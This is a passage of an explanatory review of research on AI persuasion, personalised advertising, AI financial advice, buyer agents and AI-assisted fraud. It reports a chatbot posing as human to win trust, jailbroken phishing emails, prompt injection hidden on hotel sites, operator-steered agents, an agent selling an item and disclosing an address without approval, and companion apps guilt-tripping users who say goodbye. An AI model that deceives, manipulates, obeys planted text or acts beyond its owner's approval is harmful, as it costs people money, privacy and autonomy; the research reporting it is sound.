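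Training a model specifically to persuade also helped. The researchers used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the most promising. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models and made one of them, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A fraudster or a small company might therefore not need a leading laboratory's model, although the training required tens of thousands of conversations whose effect on people's views had been measured.

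A model's size mattered less than its later training. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which was about the same size but had different later training.

The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not, according to an automated check that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. When told to rely on information, the March 2025 GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

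The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly, but it was no more persuasive. A model that makes 25 factual claims in a conversation may run out of true ones.

Newer models may have less of this problem. The chatbot that argued for government policies in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment made almost three times as many claims per message as the models in the earlier project did on average, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. But that was one model on one set of topics. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, accuracy still varied widely between models, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

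Researchers disagree about whether LLMs are more persuasive than people mainly because of facts. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", and that this partly accounted for its advantage in the quiz. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, however, the models used fewer such words than the human persuaders. Adjusting for these words didn't reduce the AI's lead, while adjusting for the number of claims removed nearly all of it. Neither study varied the number of claims or the confident wording by itself, so both explanations rest partly on correlations.

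In the petition experiments, messages that relied on facts got the fewest signatures, so the most fact-filled sales pitch may not sell the most. The successful fundraising AI did rely on facts, but they were specifically about what a donation would achieve.

### Messages fitted to personality

Personalisation, or targeting, means fitting a message to what is known about the recipient. Advertisers have long been able to guess people's personalities from their online behaviour, but someone still had to write a different advertisement for each type. Matz, Teeny and colleagues tested whether an LLM could write the tailored messages in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). Their experiments had 1,788 participants in total and covered products, exercise and climate policy.

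The model received very short instructions, such as to write an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" or for someone reserved and quiet. The researchers checked whether people preferred the version that matched their personality. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personality types made no measurable difference.

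The last experiment was the closest to real targeted advertising. The researchers already had personality scores for 297 people, and used ChatGPT to write each of them an advertisement for a weekend in Rome based on their most distinctive trait. People who saw a personalised version first said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who saw a generic one first (95% confidence interval from almost nothing to around $230). For Nike sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not statistically significant.

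Nobody in these experiments paid for anything. In a preregistered experiment from the same project, each person saw only one version of an iPhone advertisement. People rated the advertisement higher when it matched their personality, but they were not willing to pay significantly more for the phone.

### Debates with personal data

In half of the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%) than when they debated a human without them. Human debaters who had the facts did no better than those who didn't.

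To measure how much LLMs benefit from personal data, we need to compare GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The paper originally reported that difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error. In the corrected estimate, personal data raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. A large benefit is still possible, but with only 150 debates in each version, the experiment can't show that the personal data helped at all.

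Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a much smaller benefit, and they found one. They gave the model each person's initial opinion and written explanation of it, and also trained models on data that included age, gender and political views. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of around 9 points, and no method added more than 1 point. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages using data about each reader (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, 2024). These messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than generic ones. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for tailored messages.

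### Why the results conflict

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the personality experiments, argued that demographic facts are too crude for effective tailoring and that the political messages had hardly been tailored. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that the personalisation was slight, but point out that age, race and party affiliation strongly shape political opinions and that real campaigns have this sort of data. The larger experiment also supports them, because people's own explanations of their views are much more detailed than demographics and still added very little.

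How the researchers measured persuasion probably matters more. The positive results mostly come from asking people how persuasive a message seems, whereas the political experiments measured opinions before and after. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality. These ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind, since people may enjoy a message written in their own style without being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in conversations about charity, where changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

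The measured effect of tailoring also depends on the comparison message. Most of the personality experiments compared an advertisement that suited the reader with one written for a different type of person, so a preference for the first could mean that good tailoring helps or that bad tailoring hurts. Caffier and colleagues tested correctly tailored, wrongly tailored and generic posts, sorting people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Correctly tailored posts raised more money than generic ones in one of their two experiments, and wrongly tailored posts did worse in the other. A company could therefore lose some of the gains from tailoring when it misjudges its customers.

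A chatbot also personalises a conversation without any stored data, because it responds to what the person has just said. If someone says they worry about the cost of a policy, the model can talk about cost without knowing their age. The experiments with conversations therefore measured what extra data adds to a chatbot that already adapts to the user, which may be one reason the data added so little.

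Personalisation may also have a larger effect on sales than on political opinion, where its effects are small. A seller who knows that someone likes hiking can recommend boots they will want, which is more useful than describing the wrong product in an appealing way. In the eBook experiment, tying sponsored books to the reader's tastes was associated with more success.

### Assistants that remember

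None of these experiments gave the model the information a long-used personal assistant might have, such as months of conversations about someone's income, worries and past purchases. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a method for selecting from a person's history and building a profile to predict what will persuade them.

*MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasive agent designed to talk to the same customer over several years, using details of the customer's vehicle where available. The agent records what they discussed, how trusting and receptive the customer seems, which strategies have worked, and how the customer negotiates. A human salesperson remembers much the same things about loyal clients, but couldn't do so for a million people.

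The design uses personas, or customer profiles, so it doesn't show how much more real people would spend. Long memory could make an assistant more persuasive by letting it learn from failed attempts. But the quiz experiment suggests a limit, because people also remember, and they followed Claude less after noticing it had argued for a wrong answer. To measure the effect, a company would have to randomly switch off the assistant's memory for some customers and compare their purchases with other customers' over several months.

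### An equal persuader that costs less

Even if an LLM is no more persuasive than a person, it can have a larger total effect because each conversation costs much less. The researchers paid the professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for 14 minutes, while ordinary members of the public cost £2.80 for the same time. Matz and colleagues expect automated personalised advertising to cost almost nothing to run once a company has built the system.

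For a given budget, the total is simple to calculate:

extra sales = (budget ÷ cost per conversation) × extra sales per conversation

Suppose a shop has £10,000 to spend on sales chats. A ten-minute chat costs £2 with a human seller and 10 pence with an AI, and either one persuades two people in every hundred to buy something they would not otherwise have bought. The money could pay for 5,000 human chats, which would persuade 100 people, or 100,000 AI chats, which would persuade 2,000. These figures are invented, but they show that the number of people persuaded depends on the cost of each chat as well as how persuasive the seller is.

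| Circumstances | People the human sellers reach | Extra sales | People the AI reaches | Extra sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation is the only cost | 5,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| The AI is only half as persuasive | 5,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Attracting each person costs another £1 | 3,333 | 67 | 9,091 | 182 |
| Only 5,000 people are willing to talk | 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 100 |

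In the first case, the AI makes 20 times as many sales as the human sellers without being any better at selling. It would still match them if it were only a twentieth as persuasive. But if the shop has to pay £1 to attract each person, the AI makes less than three times as many sales. If only 5,000 people will talk to either the AI or the human sellers, the AI makes no extra sales, though the shop saves £9,500.

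The last two cases are probably more realistic for most companies, because people's attention is hard to get outside a paid experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. The first case best fits companies that already have an audience, such as those that run a popular assistant or a large shopping site.

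Low costs can also make it profitable to persuade people whom sellers would previously have ignored. If each extra sale earns the shop £20, a 2% chance of making one is worth 40 pence. That doesn't cover a £2 conversation with a human seller, but it leaves an average profit of 30 pence from a 10-pence conversation with an AI. For small purchases like these, there would often be no human seller for the AI to replace, so any spending it persuades people into could be additional even if a human would have been just as persuasive.

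## Can AI assistants protect savings as well as threaten them?

AI assistants can help people keep their money, and data from real investment accounts suggest that some already do. Whether an assistant helps depends largely on whose goal it is given. The chatbot that Greubel and colleagues tested led savers towards the better fund or the worse one, depending on which the researchers told it to promote. In other studies, assistants set up to help with a budget or a portfolio gave mostly sensible advice. The next step would be a buyer agent, an AI agent that searches, negotiates or pays on a consumer's behalf. It could find better deals than the consumer would, but sellers have good reason to try to influence it.

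### Five minutes about inflation

People who expect prices to rise may not know what to do about it. They could buy a car now, pay down the mortgage or move their savings out of the bank, and with so many options they may do nothing. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, tested whether talking to an AI would change this. In July 2026 they recruited about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group learned the recent inflation rate. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group did both, and the control group did neither.

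People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. This advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their spending, both planned and actual. Economists call the strength of this link pass-through:

change in spending = pass-through × change in expected inflation

As an invented example, suppose a household spends an extra $20 a month for each percentage point rise in the inflation it expects, because it wants to buy things before prices go up. Its pass-through is $20. If an AI persuades the household to cut monthly spending by $10 per point instead, its pass-through becomes −$10. The result reported here is a change in pass-through, which does not by itself mean that average spending fell or that anyone's savings grew.

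Talking to the AI barely changed how well people understood economic concepts, how uncertain they were, or how they explained inflation. Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that people may know what is going to happen without knowing what to do about it, and that the AI supplied this missing knowledge. This is encouraging when the advice is good, but advice that changes what people do without improving their understanding leaves them no better able to spot bad advice next time.

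Cutting back isn't always the right response to inflation either. A family that needs a new boiler may do better to buy it before the price goes up. The researchers also chose the topic of conversation, whereas someone who asks an assistant which television to buy may get no advice about their budget.

### A lifetime of following the advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an LLM and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated what would happen to people who always followed the LLM's advice. The simulated people start work at 22, retire at 65 and may live to 89, with realistic pay, job losses, taxes and market returns.

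For each year of a simulated person's life, the researchers took a request written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status. They replaced the figures with the simulated person's own and sent the request to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model gave written advice, then converted it into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulated person followed those amounts exactly and began the next year with the resulting wealth.

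Many of the real people in the survey had little financial wealth at any age, but in the simulation almost everyone over 30 had a sizeable buffer of savings. More than 99% owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and the proportion of their wealth in shares declined after age 45. The model put only a few per cent into riskier holdings such as individual companies, gold or cryptocurrency. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

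The researchers judged this advice against life cycle theory, which says roughly that people should save when their income is high and draw on those savings when it is low, so that their standard of living stays fairly steady. The advice was better by that standard than what most people were doing, but it relied on simple rules of thumb. Simulated people who followed it cut their spending too sharply when they lost their jobs, even if they had money available, and spent too little of their savings in retirement. An assistant can therefore protect savings too much, since one of their main purposes is to cover expenses such as rent after a job loss.

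Average wealth at retirement was about 5% higher with requests from men, people with high financial literacy or people who had used AI for financial advice before. To see why, the researchers added random labels such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't mention the writer's gender. About two thirds of the gender difference in how much the model recommended putting into shares came from men and women asking different questions, and the rest came from the model answering the same question differently depending on the label.

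The simulation assumes that people follow the assistant's advice perfectly, which is its main limitation as evidence about savings. An assistant may tell someone to save $400 a month, but that person still has to do it every month for decades. Choukhmane and colleagues say that AI's effect on households depends on both the advice and how far people follow it, and they studied only the advice.

### Index funds instead of individual shares

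The best evidence on what people do with AI advice comes from Mezzi, a wealth management platform for American investors that introduced an assistant running on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) linked the questions investors asked and the answers they received to their later trades and holdings. Using the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points.

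Investors started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes among people who had started with changes over the same period among people who hadn't. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose that early users increased the share of their money in index funds from 40% to 50%, while people who had not yet tried the assistant went from 42% to 44.4%. The estimated effect would be

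(50 − 40) − (44.4 − 42) = 7.6 percentage points

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in the popularity of index funds.

Index funds help because they spread money over many companies, so one company's bad year matters less. An investor who holds shares in only three companies takes on extra risk without a higher expected return. Baldinger measures the cost as "return loss", which is how much more a diversified portfolio with the same risk would be expected to earn. If that portfolio would earn 7% a year on average and the investor's own would earn 6%, the return loss is 1 percentage point, or 100 basis points.

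The assistant reduced return loss by 43 basis points on average, and by 101 among investors whose portfolios were initially less diversified. On $10,000, 43 basis points is $43 a year. If the money would otherwise have grown by 4.3% a year and the improvement lasted for 30 years, the investor would end up with about $4,600 more. This is an expected gain, and actual returns over a year or two could easily be lower than they would have been without the assistant.

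Nobody randomly assigned these investors to use the assistant, so the method works only if users and people who hadn't started yet would otherwise have changed their portfolios in similar ways. Someone who resolves in January to sort out their finances might both try the assistant and buy an index fund, and the purchase would then look like an effect of the assistant. People who join a wealth management platform probably also have more interest in investing, and more money to invest, than most savers. Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and reports no financial interest in the company.

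Baldinger had considered two less welcome possibilities: the assistant might encourage stock-picking by making companies easier to research, or flatter investors by agreeing with whatever they already believed. Neither seems to have been the main effect on this platform.

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about AI's investment advice. They collected daily stock recommendations from several LLMs and found the resulting portfolios undiversified. The models favoured large companies and shares that had recently done well, and chose shares mainly by how much media attention the company was getting. The portfolios did not appear to beat comparable investments.

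The two findings may be compatible. A person who asks which shares to buy will probably get a list of shares. Mezzi's users also asked about risk, retirement, taxes and how to divide up their money, and an index fund is a more natural answer to those questions. If so, the people most at risk from an honest assistant are those who have already decided to pick stocks.

### Money that earns nothing

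Households also lose money by leaving it in accounts that pay no interest. Customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo keep about $1.6 trillion in such accounts, according to a Financial Times report relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Each percentage point of interest on that sum would earn depositors about $16 billion a year. Some of the money presumably belongs to businesses or is needed for upcoming bills, so not all of it could move.

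The interest a household can gain by switching accounts is large compared with most of the effects of AI selling. A household with $10,000 in an account that pays nothing misses out on $350 a year if an equally safe account pays 3.5%. That is about 70 times the roughly $5 that AI added to each customer's annual purchases on the cross-border shopping site.

Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus professor of finance at the Wharton School, expects buyer agents to recover some of this money (Pringle, 2026, *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*). He argues that banks, insurers and phone companies have long profited from customers who stay with a worse deal because switching isn't worth the effort. More than 25 years ago he predicted that the internet would intensify price competition, but the results were mixed because people still had to do the switching themselves.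 An agent that can compare, negotiate and switch would remove that obstacle. Siegel thinks that if enough people used one, companies would have to compete harder and prices across the economy would rise more slowly.

*Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026) explains how much small obstacles can cost customers. One writer subscribed to the New York Times online and found he could cancel only by phone. He never made the call, and the payments stopped only when someone stole his credit card. Hardly anyone reads contracts. In a study of 48,154 visitors to software companies' websites, at most 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least a second.

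Page also mentions the economist Peter Diamond's finding that small search costs can, under some conditions, let companies charge as much as a monopoly would. Suppose every shop sells the same kettle for $30, and checking another shop takes $1 worth of effort. One shop can then charge $30.90, because a customer already there would save only 90 cents by going elsewhere. Once every shop charges $30.90, one of them can charge $31.80, and so on until the price is so high that customers would rather go without. Prices can rise this way because people check one shop at a time. If an agent collects ten prices at once, the shop that adds 90 cents loses the sale.

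Professional money managers may also be slow to move cash. *When Cash Wakes Up* (Hortaçsu and Yoo, 2026) studies inertia in institutional money market funds and how AI might affect it. These funds hold safe, short-term debt and serve companies and other large organisations, so the research is not direct evidence about households. But if inertia is a problem even among these investors, teaching savers about interest rates may not be enough to get them to switch.

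Siegel's argument is still a forecast. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% of American adults used AI agents and 18% thought them a good idea. (The 40% in the title is a separate figure from Channel V Media.) If agents do become common, banks that lose free deposits may also try to recover the money with account fees or more expensive loans, which would reduce the gain to households.

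### Sellers can try to steer the agent

A buyer agent protects its owner only if it serves the owner's interests, which may conflict with those of the company that runs it. In the flight test described earlier, a mild suggestion from the operator was enough to make most models recommend the expensive sponsored option. Asking for a table often prevented this, but people use agents partly to avoid reading tables. A bank has little reason to offer customers an agent that moves their deposits to a competitor. Independent assistants have less of a conflict of interest, though how much less depends on their advertising policies.

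Sellers can also try to influence agents they don't control. An agent has to rely largely on what it reads, and sellers write much of that. A hotel could rewrite its description to appeal to an LLM, pay for a higher place in the search results, or hide text on its website that instructs any visiting agent to book a room. Security researchers call this last tactic prompt injection. It could do more damage than an ordinary sales trick because people fall for different tricks, while one that works on one agent may work on every agent that uses the same model.

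LLMs also have biases that a seller could exploit without hiding anything. In Zac and Gal's clothing experiment, chatbots favoured established brands, which can charge more. The models that Carlin and colleagues tested favoured companies in the news. A company with a large publicity budget might therefore get more recommendations without paying the assistant's owner.

However, an agent can be useful without being perfectly loyal. Suppose a bank pays for an agent to recommend its 2.5% account over an equally safe one at 3.5%. A saver who follows the advice with $10,000 earns $100 a year less than in the better account, but $250 more than if the money had stayed where it earned nothing. Steering does more harm when it leads people to spend money they would have kept. Someone whose agent books an overpriced holiday that they would not otherwise have taken is worse off than if they had never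 used the agent.

Outright loss is a bigger danger. If an agent earns its owner an extra $350 a year on $10,000 but might send the whole sum to a fraudster, the average saver gains only if the chance of that loss is below about 3.4% a year. Most people would want it to be far lower, because an extra $350 does little to make up for losing everything.

AI agents can make mistakes even when no seller is dishonest. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can make payments. Pringle cites a report in The Guardian that a Muse agent sold an item on Facebook Marketplace in Toronto without the owner's approval, and gave out the owner's home address when arranging the pick-up.

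The inertia that Siegel wants agents to remove also protects people. A saver who can't be bothered to move $10,000 to a better account may not be bothered to move it into a bad investment either, and a fraudster has to keep a victim persuaded through every step of a bank transfer. An agent can ask before it moves any money, as most consumer agents did when the CMA looked in March 2026, but some people will ignore those requests, just as they ignored the better interest rate, and others will approve them without reading. It might work better to let the agent move money freely between insured accounts in the owner's own name and require confirmation before it pays anyone else. Savers would get most of the benefit of switching accounts, and a thief or persuasive seller would still have to convince a person.

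## Where have people lost savings to AI-assisted manipulation?

People have lost savings mostly to investment fraud, romance fraud and impersonation, and criminals now use AI in all three. Americans told the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that they lost $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025 (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of this, or about 4%. The losses AI caused could be more or less than that, because some victims don't know that a criminal used AI, and others would have lost their money anyway.

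### What victims reported

The table shows the FBI's figures for the frauds that depend most on persuading an individual. Romance fraud here includes calls from criminals posing as relatives in trouble. In tech support fraud, the criminal pretends to be fixing the victim's computer or account.

| Type of fraud | Reported losses, 2025 | Share lost by people aged 60 or over | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
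|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | 41% | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Tech support | $2.13 billion | 49% | $19 million (0.9%) |
| Romance | $929 million | 63% | $19 million (2.0%) |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | 52% | $7 million (0.9%) |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | 37% | $893 million (4.3%) |

The average loss in complaints about investment fraud was about $118,500, and about $208,000 among people aged 60 or over. Few people could pay that out of a month's income, so most of it presumably came from savings, borrowing or the sale of something they owned. Older people's total losses rose by 59% in a year to $7.7 billion, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000 each. Their true share is probably higher than the table shows, because complaints that didn't give an age accounted for about $4 billion of the losses.

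The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, recorded $15.9 billion in reported fraud losses in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That included more than $7.9 billion lost to investment scams and more than $3.5 billion lost to impostors, who pretend to be a government office, a company or someone the victim knows. The FTC and the FBI collect reports separately, but their totals can't be added together because the same victim may appear in both.

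Both agencies' figures leave out people who never report a loss. The FTC (2025) found that reported losses among people aged 60 or over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, largely because of losses over $100,000. Allowing for unreported fraud, it estimated their real losses in 2024 at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, even without trying to work out how much of it involves AI.

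British individuals lose nearly £1.3 billion a year to payment fraud and scams, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026). *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites a figure of £106 million a year for romance fraud. Both figures cover fraud with and without AI. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) notes that Europol, the EU's police agency, has described deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice) as a significant threat, but this is a warning about the future and doesn't include an estimate of losses.

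### What the AI figure counts

The FBI treats a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. This misses some cases, because someone who spent two months texting a supposed girlfriend may not know that software wrote her messages. The FBI acknowledges this, and treats the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved.

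The definition can also overcount. A complaint about a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI would count even if a person had written every word of the sales pitch. When a criminal did use AI, the figure includes the whole loss, not just the part that AI made possible. If a fraudster would have taken $90,000 from a victim without AI and took $100,000 with it, AI added $10,000, but the FBI's figure goes up by $100,000. So AI's contribution could be more or less than $893 million.

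Investment fraud accounted for about 70% of all losses in complaints that mentioned AI. Voice cloning accounted for a small part, though it gets a lot of attention. Victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice may imitate a relative who urgently needs money.

### Where AI enters a long fraud

Most of the investment losses come from cryptocurrency schemes, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The criminal typically befriends or courts someone online, introduces them to a fake trading platform, shows them invented profits and then blocks their withdrawals. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run many of these schemes from guarded compounds and force trafficked people to work in them.

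For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 to find out how far AI had entered this business. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders and money launderers. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on contacting strangers and building trust. That work consists mainly of scripted text conversations, which an LLM can also produce.

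All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. It mostly helped people already doing the job, who used it to translate, make their messages sound more natural and draft replies to victims. A worker could court someone in Portuguese or Arabic without speaking the language. Workers also routinely used face-swapping software to make the person on a short video call match the photographs the victim had seen.

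Using AI to find targets or to run many conversations at once was less common. Fewer than 35% of these insiders described experiments such as generating varied opening messages or having one worker handle several AI-assisted chats. None reported a scam run entirely by AI. Insiders said the main obstacle was that forced labour still cost less than an AI model. The groups also left the last stage, getting the victim to hand over large sums, to their most experienced people.

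The insiders were recruited through charities, survivor networks and the researchers' contacts, so they may not represent the whole industry. AI prices were already falling when the interviews ended, so cost may not have remained an obstacle.

Fraudsters can also use faked faces and voices without first building a relationship with the victim. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* describes AI-generated content claiming that Martin Lewis, a well-known British financial expert, had been arrested for encouraging people to use a cryptocurrency platform. People who trusted his financial advice might have taken this as a recommendation of the platform. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* cites a meta-analysis in which people correctly told deepfakes from real material about 55.5% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

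Criminals seem to get more from an LLM's writing than from its advice. Mai found that models provided limited useful information for romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive, unless the user had advanced techniques for getting round the models' restrictions. But scam compounds already have training and scripts. They ask instead for a warm, well-written message in Spanish, a request that looks harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged some, but always for the wrong reason, such as labelling a friendly joke as harassment.

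### A week of texting with an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust as well as a person could. They told participants they would text two people every day for a week, as part of a study of how relationships form online. One was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had instructions to pass as human. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in the same approach. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless phone app.

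Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described it as a very good listener, and another said talking to it was "almost addictive". A few briefly suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it.

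Those percentages amount to ten people and four people, so the experiment is too small to show how large AI's advantage is. The AI also recommended a productivity tool while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, and some participants may have preferred the productivity tool. The human partners were doing this as part of their ordinary jobs, and a worker in a compound, who has months of practice and faces violence for missing a quota, might do better.

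Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone $50,000. The researchers chose it because scammers similarly get victims to install fake trading apps, and they say the 46% should not be read as a prediction of financial losses. Participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most of a real scammer's targets drop out at the first message. Still, the experiment shows that a 2025 model could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had not been warned, which is the most labour-intensive part of the fraud.

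### Phishing emails to older people

Phishing is much quicker. The criminal sends a message that appears to come from someone trustworthy, hoping the recipient will click a link and enter a password or card number. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked a link. Of the 268 emails, 12 (4.5%) led to a click.

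The trial didn't compare AI-written emails with emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made anyone more likely to click. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. Clicking is also only the first step towards losing money. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam before his bank declined the payment.

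An earlier experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), did include human writers. In it, 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that AI had tailored to them without human help, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for the control emails. By late 2024, then, AI could match an expert at this task but did not beat one. Matching experts is still useful to criminals because the AI's emails cost much less.

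The two experiments used different emails, recipients and ways of choosing what to write, so the difference between 54% and 11% doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool.

### Losses were rising before ChatGPT

Fraud losses were growing quickly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Losses reported to the FBI grew about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, when they reached $20.9 billion. In dollars, losses rose slightly faster after ChatGPT, by about $3.5 billion a year compared with $3 billion before.

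This means nobody can attribute the doubling since 2022 to AI, though AI may still have had an effect, since growth might have slowed even more without it. Other things changed over the same years, including the scale of scams on social media. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) compares 2025 with 2020, and scammers can find and contact people there without AI. Some of the increase in impostor scams also comes from crude mass texts. Reports of government impostors rose by 40% in 2025, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to fake messages about unpaid road tolls.

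Some figures are consistent with a growing role for AI. In 2024 the number of fraud reports to the FTC was stable, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More convincing messages could have caused the increase, but so could a shift towards more effective kinds of scam or a change in who reports fraud.

Investment fraud shows a different pattern. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the FBI's figures for 2024 and 2025 and finds that complaints rose by a factor of about 1.5 and losses by about 1.3, so the average loss fell from roughly $137,000 to $118,500. This would be expected if AI let criminals reach more people, including some with less money, but more workers or more advertising would have the same result. According to the paper, AI use in these frauds probably grew between the two years, but this can't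 be checked against the FBI's published counts of AI-related complaints, which start with 2025.

Posts on an underground forum suggest that AI has spread unevenly among criminals. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) searched the forum for 32 AI-related terms, such as the names of chatbots and deepfake tools. The forum's sections on hacking, stolen cards and fraud are about equally busy, but discussion of AI was heavily concentrated in the hacking section. The forum may be a poor guide to romance scams, though, because people who deal in stolen card numbers have less need for long conversations than romance scammers do, and scam compounds may not discuss their methods on a public forum.

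Comparing losses across languages might give a better estimate. If AI translation has made a large difference, losses should have risen faster since 2022 among speakers of languages that few workers in the compounds know than among speakers of Chinese or English. This comparison would require national statistics that measure fraud in the same way.

### Companion apps that don't want users to leave

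Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner to talk to, and make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Unlike romance scammers, they don't normally hide that the companion is an AI. But they have a financial reason to keep people talking, and some of their chatbots put emotional pressure on users who try to leave.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly before sending a goodbye message from a prepared list, although the paper calls these "real farewells". In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so early or implied that the companion would suffer alone. Others hinted at something the user would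 miss, or described the companion physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

The researchers then built their own companion and tested these tactics on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat, participants said goodbye and got either a polite farewell or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

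| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

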